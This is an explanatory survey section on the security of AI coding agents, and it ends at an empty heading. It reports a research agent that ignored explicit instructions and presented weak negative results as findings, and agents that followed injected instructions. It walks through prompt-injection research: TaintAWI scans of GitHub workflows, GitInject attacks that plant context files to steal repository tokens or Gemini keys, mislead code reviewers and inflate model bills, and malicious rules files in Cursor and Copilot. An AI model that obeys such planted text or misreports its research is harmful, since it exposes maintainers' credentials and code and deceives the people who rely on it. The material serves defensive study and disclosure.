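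An agent can stay within its task and still write vulnerable code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks, which required the agent to fill in the affected function, write the whole file or rebuild a larger part of the source code. The specifications described only what the program should do. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it. The main score counts only code that passes both sets of tests, because an empty program would resist every attack.

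Six models from 2026 produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5, released in June, had the best combined score. Anthropic has since replaced it with Fable 5.1, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6. Wu and colleagues repeated the test on four of the models with one extra sentence that asked for secure code:

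| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

The reminder is worth including in a prompt, since it adds only one sentence and nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Even with it, more than half of the tasks ended without secure, working code.

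More testing by the agent does not necessarily make its code secure. Kimi K3 wrote a service that imports uploaded archives and expanded its own test script from 27 to 33 checks. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. It let the uploaded file specify which kinds of object the program should create. The fix is to use a restricted loader that accepts only plain data, as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did.

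The models did best where security depends on a local check that careful programmers include anyway. For memory-safety errors, such as reading past the end of a buffer, 34.3% of attempts both worked and were secure. The rate was 18.3% for access control. It was 0.7% where the program had to withhold certain data, because the specification did not identify that data.

Every task comes from a place where a real program had a vulnerability, and Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases, so these percentages do not mean that three quarters of all agent-written code is vulnerable. Several of the researchers work for the Qwen team at Alibaba, whose model wrote the specifications and helped write many of the tests, but that model scored in the middle of the group. An earlier benchmark, SecureVibeBench, gave a similar result on 105 C and C++ tasks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research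 for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the benchmark's best combination of agent and model produced correct and secure code 23.8% of the time.

The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* covers seven programming languages, but not the configuration languages developers usually use for workflows and cloud infrastructure. Its rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent gives a workflow too many permissions.

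### Existing vulnerabilities as templates

Agents also imitate insecure code they find in the repository. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents two versions of each C or C++ task. Similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check in one version but not in the other. They used 20 such pairs from five real projects and ran each version five times.

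All five models wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure. The share of secure results fell by 35.4 percentage points on average, and from 91.0% to 42.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in September 2026, also declined. These scores look much better than those of Wu and colleagues partly because the test was easier to pass, requiring only that the project build and withstand one known harmful input.

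In a second experiment, agents wrote web applications in repositories that already contained unrelated ones, and the effect was much smaller. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. An instruction to follow the existing code style doubled the drop for GLM-5.3, from 4.5 to 9.0 points. Many context files contain similar instructions.

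When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable C and C++ code, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. The models evidently contained much of the knowledge needed to avoid these errors but did not use it when generating the code. A separate review step could therefore catch some of the errors, even with the same model.

### Invented package names

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the 2024 test in which 16 models invented more than 205,000 package names. Churilov gave the same programming questions to five models in April 2026, collected 199,840 answers, and checked every package name against the live Python and JavaScript package registries.

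In a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, between 3.6% and 5.0% of each model's package mentions referred to packages that did not exist. In 2024, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, and the best model's rate was 3.59%. The leading models have therefore hardly improved, but DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new test, had caught up with the others. Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 have successors.

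All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several products. Someone registered about 1% of the invented names within six months. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed.

The models had no tools and gave single answers, so the test is better evidence of how often an attacker gets an opportunity than of how often an agent installs something harmful.

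Smaller models that developers run on their own machines may do worse. *Names Can Hurt* (August 2026) reports that a detector classified 179 of 823 package names (21.7%) as invented. Only about half of those were missing from the Python registry, which would put the real rate near 11%. The detector was unreliable because it flagged existing packages whose descriptions looked suspicious.

### Machine-learning pipelines and open-ended research

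Tests of agents on machine-learning work usually produce a score that a program can calculate. In PostTrainBench, a 2026 benchmark, an agent has a fixed time to improve a small language model through further training, and the score is the model's performance on question-answering tests. This task resembles a real training pipeline. A good score shows that the agent can improve a measure that someone else chose.

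Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed that help. They asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, additional credit for graphics processors, and web access. It completed all the engineering without human help, and the original authors then graded its papers.

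They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had proposed research directions close to the authors' own but tested them on small hand-made or synthetic datasets, then presented the weak negative results as findings. It used less than half of its model budget. Automated reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the agent responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. It also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

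The graders knew that an agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had similar problems, so the harness is less likely to explain them. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both models.

The result suggests that a finished paper from an unattended research pipeline is poor evidence of progress, and that a person still has to check whether the experiments answer the research question.

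### Wasted work

Agents also repeat their own work. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,200 runs on software-repair tasks. The runs used either Claude Code, with Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5, or a simpler program, Mini-SWE-Agent, with Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M3 or Qwen-3.5 Plus. Sonnet 4.6 came out in early 2026 and now has a successor.

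The researchers looked for three habits in the agents: reading code that an earlier step had already retrieved, writing scripts nearly identical to earlier ones, and rerunning the same tests without changing the fix.

| Wasted work | Claude Code, tasks affected | Claude Code, share of cost | Mini-SWE-Agent, highest share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated reading | 64.33% | about 5% | 11.41% |
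| Similar scripts | 20.67% | 1.02% | 9.57% |
| Repeated tests | 49.67% | under 1% | 5.39% |
| Any of the three | 79.00% | 6.86% | 22.75% |

Half of Claude Code's repeated reading happened because subagents return only a summary, so the main agent had to fetch the same code again. In one run, the agent ran a test the same way eight times and got the same module error each time. Such loops can become expensive in a headless run.

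A search tool that uses the structure of the code did not reliably help, and in one configuration it raised the cost by 28.14%. Skills that agents wrote from records of earlier runs cut the cost by at most 22.32%. A short set of general skills written by the researchers cut it by between 7.88% and 41.73%. The largest saving exceeds the share of cost that the three habits account for, so the skills probably shortened other parts of the work too.

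### How small error rates accumulate

A pipeline needs several steps to succeed together. If each of *n* independent steps succeeds with probability *p*, the whole run succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. For ten steps at 95% each, that is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599

so about 60% of runs are entirely correct. For 95% of runs to be correct, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

Now suppose that a check after every step catches half of the errors and never rejects correct work. Its effect depends on what happens to an error it catches:

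| Arrangement | Entirely correct | Stopped by the check | Finished with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 59.9% | 0% | 40.1% |
| The check stops the run | 59.9% | 22.4% | 17.8% |
| Someone repairs the error and the run continues | 77.6% | 0% | 22.4% |

Repair halves the error rate at each step from 5% to 2.5%, so a ten-step run has a 77.6% chance of finishing correctly (0.975¹⁰). Stopping the run does not increase the number of correct results, but it more than halves the number of bad ones that reach users. It lets through fewer bad results than repair does, because a repaired run continues and can go wrong again.

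The assumption that a model reviewer catches half of the errors is realistic for some models. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol found 55.8% of the vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 5.5 found 74.0% and GPT-6 Sol found 76.2%.

The assumption that the check never rejects correct work is much less realistic. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports both kinds of error for ten model reviewers. Opus 5.5 accepted 77.0% of the wrong work and rejected 7.8% of the correct work. Ten independent checks with that false-rejection rate would stop 56% of entirely correct runs. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40.4% of the wrong work, but it also rejected 58.4% of the correct work, so it was barely better than chance at telling them apart.

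### Where the independence assumption fails

The 60% figure assumes that each step succeeds 95% of the time when all the earlier steps were correct; the steps need not be independent. If one cause, such as a misread task, accounts for the failures at every step, the failures fall in the same few runs, and up to 95% of runs could be entirely correct.

Combining checks helps less, however, when they fail for the same reasons. In the code-review results, five of the reviewers each missed between 23.8% and 44.5% of the vulnerabilities. By a rough calculation, all five together would have missed about 0.5% if their misses had been independent. Yet even the full, larger set of reviewers in the study missed 8.7% combined. Some vulnerabilities are evidently hard for every model, so a second or third model reviewer adds less than it would if misses were independent.

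Errors can also carry over from one run to the next. The results of Sun and colleagues suggest that if a scheduled agent merges a vulnerability today, similar code it writes next week is more likely to contain one. The single-run calculation always starts from 95%, but the actual starting point may be lower as uncorrected errors build up in the repository.

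## Scans of public workflows for exploitable designs

Researchers can look for workflows that are vulnerable to prompt injection by reading public workflow files, without attacking anybody. Wang and colleagues did this for 13,392 workflows in May 2026, after reports such as Aikido's PromptPwnd had described individual cases. In the flaw they call agentic workflow injection, text that an outsider controls enters an agent's prompt and influences what the agent or the rest of the workflow does with the workflow's authority.

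### Two patterns in the issue labeller

The labeller on the Codex repository has both of the patterns that Wang and colleagues define.

In Prompt-to-Agent, a sentence in the issue changes how Codex uses its tools. The job's permissions limit the harm. A fork's copy of the full workflow file for OpenAI's *Issue Labeler* gives the job that runs Codex a token that can only read the repository's contents.

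In Prompt-to-Script, the sentence changes the list of labels that Codex returns, and the script in the second job applies that list. The list counts as trusted in this design because the maintainers' own agent produced it, although a stranger may have determined its contents.

The standard fix for classic script injection stops neither pattern. GitHub's *Script injections* lists issue titles, bodies and similar fields as untrusted, and the documentation for CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, recommends storing such text in an environment variable before a script uses it. The simplified labeller already stores its list of labels this way, which stops a label from running as a command, but the script still applies a label that a stranger chose. The fix doesn't protect the prompt either, because the model has to interpret the text to do its job.

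An easy fix for the simplified script would be to check the labels against an approved list before applying them. This check would matter most in a repository where another workflow treats a label as a sign of a maintainer's approval.

The labeller does take the issue number from GitHub's data about the event, so the person who opens an issue can influence the labels on that issue only. An example workflow that Google published for its Gemini agent lacked this protection. It collected several issues and asked Gemini to return labels for each one, along with its issue number. The script checked the labels but did not check that the number came from the original batch, so someone who opened one issue could have changed the labels on another issue or on a pull request. Google updated the workflow after Wang and colleagues reported the problem.

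### How taint analysis works

Taint analysis traces where untrusted data can travel in a program. Static taint analysis, the kind Wang and colleagues use, does so without running the program. The analyst lists the sources, where outsiders' data enters, and the sinks, where that data could do damage. The tool marks data from a source as tainted, along with every value that receives tainted data. If a tainted value reaches a sink, the tool reports the path.

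Suppose a script copies an issue's title into a variable, inserts the variable into a longer text and executes that text as a command. The title is the source, the variable and the longer text form the path, and the command is the sink. A check that rejects dangerous titles, called a sanitiser, would break the path.

Wang and colleagues built TaintAWI, a tool that applies this method to workflow files. Its sources are fields that outsiders can fill in, such as issue titles, comments, branch names and commit messages. The sink for Prompt-to-Agent is the prompt of an agent that has tools. For Prompt-to-Script, the sink is a later operation that can change something, such as a command that edits an issue or pushes code.

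TaintAWI processes a workflow in five steps:

1. It looks up the actions that the workflow calls. Wang and colleagues had prepared this information by having a language model read the metadata and documentation of 1,033 actions. The model recorded which inputs become prompts, which outputs contain text from a model and which settings restrict callers. In a sample of 100 records, 95.9% of its entries matched the researchers' own.
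2. It converts the file into a structured description of the triggers, jobs, steps and conditions.
3. It builds a dependency graph, in which each node is a value or a place where something executes. Control-flow edges show what can run after what, and data-flow edges show where a value can go.
4. It follows the taint along the data-flow edges.
5. It checks whether an outsider could start the path, or whether a guard, such as a list of permitted users, would stop them.

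In the labeller, the issue's title and body go into the prompt. Codex's final message becomes the first job's output `labels`, which then goes through an environment variable to the command that edits the issue.

There is a gap in the middle of this path, since no line of code copies the prompt into the answer. An ordinary taint tool would stop there. TaintAWI closes the gap with an extra rule:

τ(u) = 1, u ∈ Prompt(A), v ∈ Output(A) ⇒ τ(v) = 1

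Here τ = 1 means "tainted", and A is one call to an action. If any prompt input of that call is tainted, TaintAWI treats everything the model writes as tainted too. This rule is designed to overestimate taint, since a model may well ignore what a stranger wrote. But without it, the tool found only 103 of the 496 cases that the researchers confirmed, and none of the Prompt-to-Script cases.

Wang and colleagues do not count a warning in the prompt as a guard, because the model processes it together with the hostile text. The defensive instructions that Khelifi and colleagues found in 9.4% of Markdown workflows would therefore not count as guards.

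Four other scanners each found 66 to 78 of the confirmed cases and raised 831 to 2,079 alerts. None found a Prompt-to-Script case. The comparison favours TaintAWI because all the confirmed cases come from its reports. CodeQL, one of the four, has since gained prompt-injection detection, but for GitHub Actions, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026) lists only corrections to existing checks.

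### What the scan found

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Workflows scanned | 13,392, in 10,792 repositories |
| Workflows with a path from outside text to a sink | 881 |
| Paths blocked by an effective guard | 362 |
| Workflows that TaintAWI reported | 519 |
| Confirmed as exploitable after manual review | 496, in 440 repositories |
| Previously unknown | 343 |
| Selected for disclosure | 187 |
| Answers from maintainers | 26 |
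| Accepted or fixed | 24 |

The 496 confirmed cases make up about 3.7% of the 13,392 workflows. In 429 of these cases, the outside text came from an issue's title or body. In 391 cases the workflow could change something on GitHub, such as a label or a comment, and in 307 it could run shell commands or other tools. Only four cases involved sending data out over the network.

Most of the confirmed cases involve no coding agent. GitHub's `ai-inference` action, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer as text, accounts for 393 of the 496. These are all Prompt-to-Script cases, because the action has no tools for an outsider to steer. The other 103 are all Prompt-to-Agent cases, and 26 of them, including the labeller, are also Prompt-to-Script. Excluding the `ai-inference` workflows from both counts lowers the share to roughly 0.8%.

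Part of the `ai-inference` total comes from projects that copied a GitHub template for summarising new issues. The template inserted the model's answer directly into a shell command, so an outsider could influence the answer and, through it, the command. This design combined Prompt-to-Script with classic script injection. GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026 by passing the answer through an environment variable. Existing copies did not receive the fix, and 93 of the 519 reported workflows still used the old version.

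The disclosure figures provide only limited confirmation of the findings. Of the 343 previously unknown cases, Wang and colleagues selected 187 for disclosure, all from repositories that had at least one star or a successful workflow run. The other 156 were apparently in repositories with neither, so many of them may never have been in use. The researchers formally reported 85 of the 187. For the other 102, they found no private way to report a vulnerability, so they first asked the maintainers to provide one.

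The 24 accepted or fixed cases nevertheless include established projects. The maintainers of nnU-Net, a medical-imaging tool, and XTuner, a toolkit for training language models, fixed their workflows. Both flaws received entries in the CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. OpenAI acknowledged the report about its labeller.

### Access controls in actions and in workflows

Only 21 of the 1,033 actions let a maintainer specify who may call them. Yet Ogenrwot and colleagues found that 85% of workflows triggered by issues or comments restrict who can start them. The two findings are compatible because a few actions account for most of the use, and the two most popular coding-agent actions are among the 21.

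By default, only people with write access to a repository can run OpenAI's action or Claude Code's action, according to OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* and Anthropic's *Security* (2025). *Security* calls the option that lifts this restriction risky and reserves it for workflows with very limited permissions, such as issue labelling. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* warns that maintainers can also weaken the check by allowing bots to trigger the agent.

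Dividing the confirmed cases by the number of workflows that use each action gives very different rates:

| Action | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Approximate share | Can restrict callers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ai-inference` | 795 | 393 | 49% | No |
| `run-gemini-cli` | 244 | 31 | 13% | No |
| `claude-code-base-action` | 227 | 20 | 9% | No |
| `codex-action` | 492 | 14 | 3% | Yes |
| `claude-code-action` | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |

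The pattern suggests that a restrictive default protects many projects whose maintainers took no precautions themselves, but it isn't proof, because maintainers use these actions for different tasks. A workflow that summarises every new issue has to accept text from strangers, while one that responds to a maintainer's request can exclude them.

Maintainers seldom add a guard of their own. Among the 881 workflows with a path from outside text to a sink, 335 had an effective guard in the action's settings, and only 56 (6%) had one in the workflow's own conditions. The 6% is hard to compare with the 85% from Ogenrwot and colleagues, who counted all workflows with an issue or comment trigger, not only those with a path to a sink. They also excluded general model-calling actions, and they regard their measure of access restrictions as exploratory.

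### What "confirmed" means

Wang and colleagues reviewed all 519 reports by hand and rejected 23 as false alarms, for a precision of 95.6%. They judged the other 496 exploitable under a threat model in which the attacker is an outsider with an ordinary GitHub account who can open issues, propose changes and post comments. They counted a case as exploitable if the attacker's text could reach a sink and no effective guard prevented it.

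This definition covers a wide range of harm, from a wrong label to a command executed on the runner. It also concerns the workflow's design rather than the outcome of an attack. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a missing secret, a failing workflow or a repository's policies could make a path difficult to exploit in practice.

The model might also refuse to follow the attacker's instructions. TaintAWI does not test how models respond, and Isbarov and colleagues found that newer models mostly resisted instructions in pull requests and issues. Attacks on some of the 103 Prompt-to-Agent cases would therefore probably fail with a current model, particularly if they require the agent to do something plainly hostile.

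Refusal offers less protection in Prompt-to-Script cases. A stranger who wants an "urgent" label can exaggerate the consequences of a bug. The issue then contains no instruction for the model to refuse, and the script applies the label. A check on the output can limit which labels a stranger can obtain, whichever model the workflow uses.

### What the scan misses

The 3.7% covers only workflows that call an action on the researchers' list. The scan can miss projects that start an agent with a shell command or through GitHub Agentic Workflows, and these two methods now account for more than half of the new agentic workflows that Ogenrwot and colleagues found. *GH-AWTrace* (2026) collected 25,014 GitHub Agentic Workflows from 5,051 repositories, nearly twice as many workflows as Wang and colleagues scanned. The 3.7% can't be applied to these workflows because GitHub Agentic Workflows has its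 own controls on what an agent may output.

The number of public workflows that use these tools has also grown. Wang and colleagues found 5,212 workflows that use Claude Code's action. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub and found about 30,300 files that refer to it. Part of the difference may come from how they counted, because Wang and colleagues excluded forks.

TaintAWI misses some vulnerabilities even within its own set of workflows. The researchers sampled 400 alerts that TaintAWI had not raised, 100 from each of the four other scanners, and found 13 real vulnerabilities. If the same rate applied to all such alerts, TaintAWI would have missed up to about 190 cases. The true number among these alerts is probably lower, because several scanners may have flagged the same workflow, but there may be other vulnerabilities that no scanner found. The missed cases in the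 sample mostly involved actions or script commands that TaintAWI's rules did not fully describe.

The method can also miss exploitable workflows in which the agent fetches a stranger's text itself. Wang and colleagues advise maintainers to put only the issue's number into the prompt and let the agent retrieve the issue with a restricted command. That separates the stranger's text from the maintainers' instructions, but the agent still reads it. Since an issue number is not a tainted source, TaintAWI could pass such a workflow even if the agent followed an instruction in the issue. It could also miss a context file that a contributor changes in a pull request, because the file reaches the agent through the copied repository and not through a field in the event data.

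The scan also excludes flaws inside an action's own code, such as the one Microsoft (2026) reported in Claude Code's action. Researchers could use the 562,877 archives of execution logs in *GH-AWTrace* to check whether agents took the paths that a static tool predicts.

Counts of exploitable workflows also depend on the threat model. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,174 hijackable GitHub workflows in the same month, but its threat model also includes workflows that a maintainer starts after an outsider has supplied the text.

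## Live experiments with prompt injection in pipelines

Isbarov and colleagues attacked real workflows in repositories they had created for the purpose. They tested whether a model would follow a stranger's instruction and whether the runner would let the resulting action succeed, neither of which can be established by scanning workflow files.

### How GitInject works

The GitInject framework starts each run by creating a public GitHub repository with the workflow under test, some source code and the secrets the workflow needs. It then opens an issue or a pull request that contains the attack, waits for GitHub to run the workflow, records the outcome and deletes the repository.

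The attacker in these tests is an outsider who can open issues and pull requests and post comments, but cannot push to the main branch or see secrets. The agent starts automatically, without a maintainer's approval.

The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows. Two of the workflows use Claude Code, one to review pull requests and one to sort issues. The other three use Codex, Google's Gemini agent and Cline, an open-source coding agent. The researchers ran each attack five times with each model they tested in that workflow.

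Most of the attacks leave a trace on GitHub if they succeed, such as a token in a public comment, so a program checked for that trace. The program doesn't interpret text as instructions, so the attacks couldn't influence its verdict. A misled code review leaves no such trace, because the attack succeeds when the reviewer fails to mention a flaw. A language model therefore judged these reviews, and the researchers checked each verdict by hand.

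### What the attackers wanted and which assumptions failed

The eleven attacks have four goals. Some attacks apply to several workflows, which gives 23 combinations of attack and workflow. A combination counts as successful if the attack worked with at least one model.

| Attacker's goal | Trust assumption that failed | Successful combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | Every program in the job may safely read what is on the runner | 5 of 10 |
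| Get a flawed change past the reviewer | Guidance on what to review comes from the project's owner | 5 of 6 |
| List the owner's private repositories | Only trusted people will ask the agent for help | 1 of 3 |
| Run up the owner's model bill | Every contribution is worth the cost of a full review | 4 of 4 |

The credential thefts depend on how the runner is set up. GitHub's standard checkout step normally stores the repository token with the working copy so that later steps can use it. This was reasonable when those steps were fixed scripts, but an agent in the same job can also read the token and publish it in the review comment it is supposed to write. Google's workflow turns this storage off, but its agent could still find a token elsewhere on the runner.

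In the attack on the reviewer's judgement, a pull request added code to protect web forms against forged requests. The code had a subtle flaw that could let an attacker work out a secret value from small differences in response time. The pull request also added a context file claiming that a separate security team reviews this kind of code. Claude accepted this limit on its review and reported only unrelated problems. When the researchers left out the context file, Claude reported the flaw.

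One attack runs up the repository owner's bill with a very long pull request that keeps the agent working. Claude Code's action resends the conversation on every cycle, so the owner pays for the long text several times. One such run cost $1.11 with Claude Opus 4.7, and a run in which the model refused still cost $0.32. Isbarov and colleagues project that a hundred of these pull requests would cost $32 to $111, though they did not test this.

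### Pull-request text compared with context files

The harness puts a pull request's description in the prompt as material to review, but it loads a context file from the same pull request as the project's own guidance. Claude Code's action instructs the model to "always read and follow" that file. The harness therefore gives a contributor's file the same authority as the owner's instructions before any maintainer has merged it.

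The table shows how many attacks succeeded through each route. The GPT models faced only two attacks in ordinary text because the Codex workflow doesn't handle issues.

| Model | Pull-request or issue text | Context file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
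| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview resisted every attack in ordinary text but followed the instructions in both context files. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced, resisted attacks by both routes. The table leaves out the attack meant to run up the bill, which did work on Opus 4.7 through ordinary text. That attack asks the agent to do more work, so a cautious model has little reason to refuse.

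Isbarov and colleagues argue that once the harness has loaded a context file, the model cannot distinguish it from one that the owner wrote. The results for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 suggest that a model can still judge what the file asks for. The experiment does not show whether that ability comes from training, general capability or the instructions in the harness. Not every newer model has it, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the test, followed both files.

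### Paired controls

To rule out the possibility that the context files simply contained more persuasive attacks, the researchers delivered the same payload by both routes, with the same model and workflow. They tested two payloads on each of the seven models that had followed instructions in context files. In ten of the 14 comparisons, the attack worked from the context file but failed from the pull request's text. In the other four, it worked by both routes.

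Attempts to steal Gemini's model key succeeded or failed depending on where the injected instruction was placed. The Gemini program withholds the key from the commands it starts, but a command can still recover the key from the running program. With each of the three Gemini models, the theft failed in all five runs when the instruction was in the pull request's description and succeeded in all five when it was in the context file.

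The exact wording of an attack seems to matter little. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote ten paraphrases of each of two attacks, and the researchers tested each paraphrase on Sonnet 4.5 twice, once in a context file and once in pull-request text. All 20 attacks in context files succeeded, and all 20 in pull-request text failed.

These controls show that the route matters, but not which part of it does. A context file has a different label, appears at a different point in the model's input and, in Claude's case, comes with advice to obey it.

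Default settings also limit how many projects an outsider could attack this way. The Claude and Codex review workflows start on `pull_request`, so a run from a public fork normally lacks the model key, and both actions normally require the user who triggers them to have write access. The Claude and Codex results therefore apply mainly to projects that have relaxed these defaults or where a maintainer asks the agent to review a stranger's pull request. Stealing the Gemini key requires the non-default trigger `pull_request_target`.

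The results may also be out of date. Isbarov and colleagues reported the vulnerabilities to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before publishing the attacks, and any of these companies may have changed its product in response.

### What five runs can show

An attack that fails five times out of five may still work sometimes. Isbarov and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard way of estimating the range of success rates that fits a small sample. When there are no successes in *n* runs, the upper end of the 95% interval is

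z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

For five runs, the upper end is 3.84 / 8.84, or 43.4%. To bring it down to 5%, the researchers would have needed 73 runs without a success, and for 1%, 381. The difference matters because an attacker can try again. If the true rate were 20%, five runs would all fail about a third of the time, but an attacker who tried ten times would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

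Five runs are much better evidence that the routes differ. If the route made no difference and five of ten runs succeeded, the chance that those five would be exactly the context-file runs is 1 in 252.

The results as a whole also suggest that most true success rates are either well below 43.4% or close to 100%. GitInject's detailed results for GitHub cover 54 combinations of attack, workflow and model, and every one succeeded either five times or not at all. If many of the true rates were around 40%, most of those combinations would have had mixed results. These results don't show that any particular model is safe against an untested attack.

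### Replication on GitLab and Hugging Face

The context-file attack needs only a checkout step and a harness that trusts the file, and neither is specific to GitHub. Isbarov and colleagues also tried two of the Claude Code attacks, the token theft and the misled review, on GitLab and Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models. Both attacks worked from a context file in all five runs on all three platforms.

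When the injected instructions were in the pull request's text, both attacks failed every time on GitHub and GitLab. On Hugging Face, the token theft worked in all five runs, and the attempt to mislead the review worked in one. The researchers suspect that their Hugging Face agent does not separate a contributor's text from the operator's instructions, but they did not inspect it closely enough to confirm this.

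The researchers wrote the workflows for GitLab and Hugging Face themselves, so the results don't cover the platforms' own AI products. The results do show that a model's resistance to hostile text depends partly on how the surrounding program presents that text.

### Why simulators mislead

Most earlier tests of prompt injection use simulated tools. The model proposes an action, and the test program returns an imitation result without carrying out the action. Simulation takes fewer resources than running real workflows, but a simulated pipeline can omit the part that determines whether an attack works.

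Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, with live runs of the same 69 test cases. In the live runs, 14 attacks succeeded and 55 failed.

| Simulator | Real successes it predicted | Real failures it called successes | Agreement with live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 of 14 | 8 of 55 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

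AgentDojo missed 71.4% of the attacks that worked live, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all of them. InjecAgent and ToolEmu still have higher agreement scores than AgentDojo because most attacks fail, so a program that always predicted failure would also score 79.7%.

The attacks that the simulator misses generally rely on something that exists only on a real runner. When a model follows an instruction to read the stored token, the simulated shell returns nothing, so the simulator records the attack as a failure. It makes the opposite error, recording a success for an attack that would fail on a real runner, when the real sandbox hides a variable or blocks an outgoing connection and the simulator does neither.

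GitHub's own rules can also stop an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed an attack in which the output of a failed test would lead a repair agent to move a release label to unreviewed code. It worked in five live runs from the repository owner's account. When the attack came from an outsider's fork, the repair workflow never started because GitHub did not supply the pull request information it needed. Isbarov and colleagues dropped the attack from their results.

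The miss rates shouldn't be applied to these simulators in general. Isbarov and colleagues chose six of the ten underlying tasks because they depend on live runner state, and the simulators weren't designed for CI/CD. With only 14 successful attacks, the 95% interval for AgentDojo's miss rate is also wide, from 45.4% to 88.3%. A simulator that reproduced the runner's files and credentials would presumably miss fewer attacks.

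### Coding editors on developers' machines

Context files are a risk on a developer's own machine too. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with coding rules that a developer might download from a public collection. They added 314 malicious instructions to the rules, drawing on techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They then gave the editor an ordinary request to refactor a project.

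When Cursor chose the model automatically, the attacks succeeded in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests, depending on the project. The researchers compared other combinations of model and tool on one TypeScript project. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the hidden instruction in 76.8% of tests in Cursor but 41.1% in Copilot, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 69.1% of tests in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. As in Qu and colleagues' tests of scope violations, the same model behaved quite differently in different harnesses.

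These rates are probably far higher than a developer using default settings would face today. Liu and colleagues switched on automatic approval of all commands, used models from mid-2025 and ran each test once. They also counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that matched only part of the intended one, although a manual check found that 89.6% of the successful attacks were complete.

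Wording mattered more here than in GitInject. In a smaller test with 20 instructions, changing the developer's request made little difference, and between 15 and 19 attacks still worked. Removing the text that presented the hidden instruction as a necessary part of the job reduced the successes to one or none. The two findings are compatible because GitInject's paraphrases changed the attack's phrasing but kept its purpose. An attack may still work when reworded but fail if it gives the agent no plausible reason to act.

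*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) restates these results without new measurements and extends the warning to skills, repository files and connected services. It also describes an agent that was told to look for cloud credentials. The agent first searched the whole machine and, when that was slow, narrowed the search to the user's home folder, so an attacker doesn't need to know how the victim's machine is organised.

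A developer who imports such a file has at least chosen to trust it, but in GitInject the file comes from the contributor whose work the agent is reviewing, and nobody on the project has accepted it.

### The public competition

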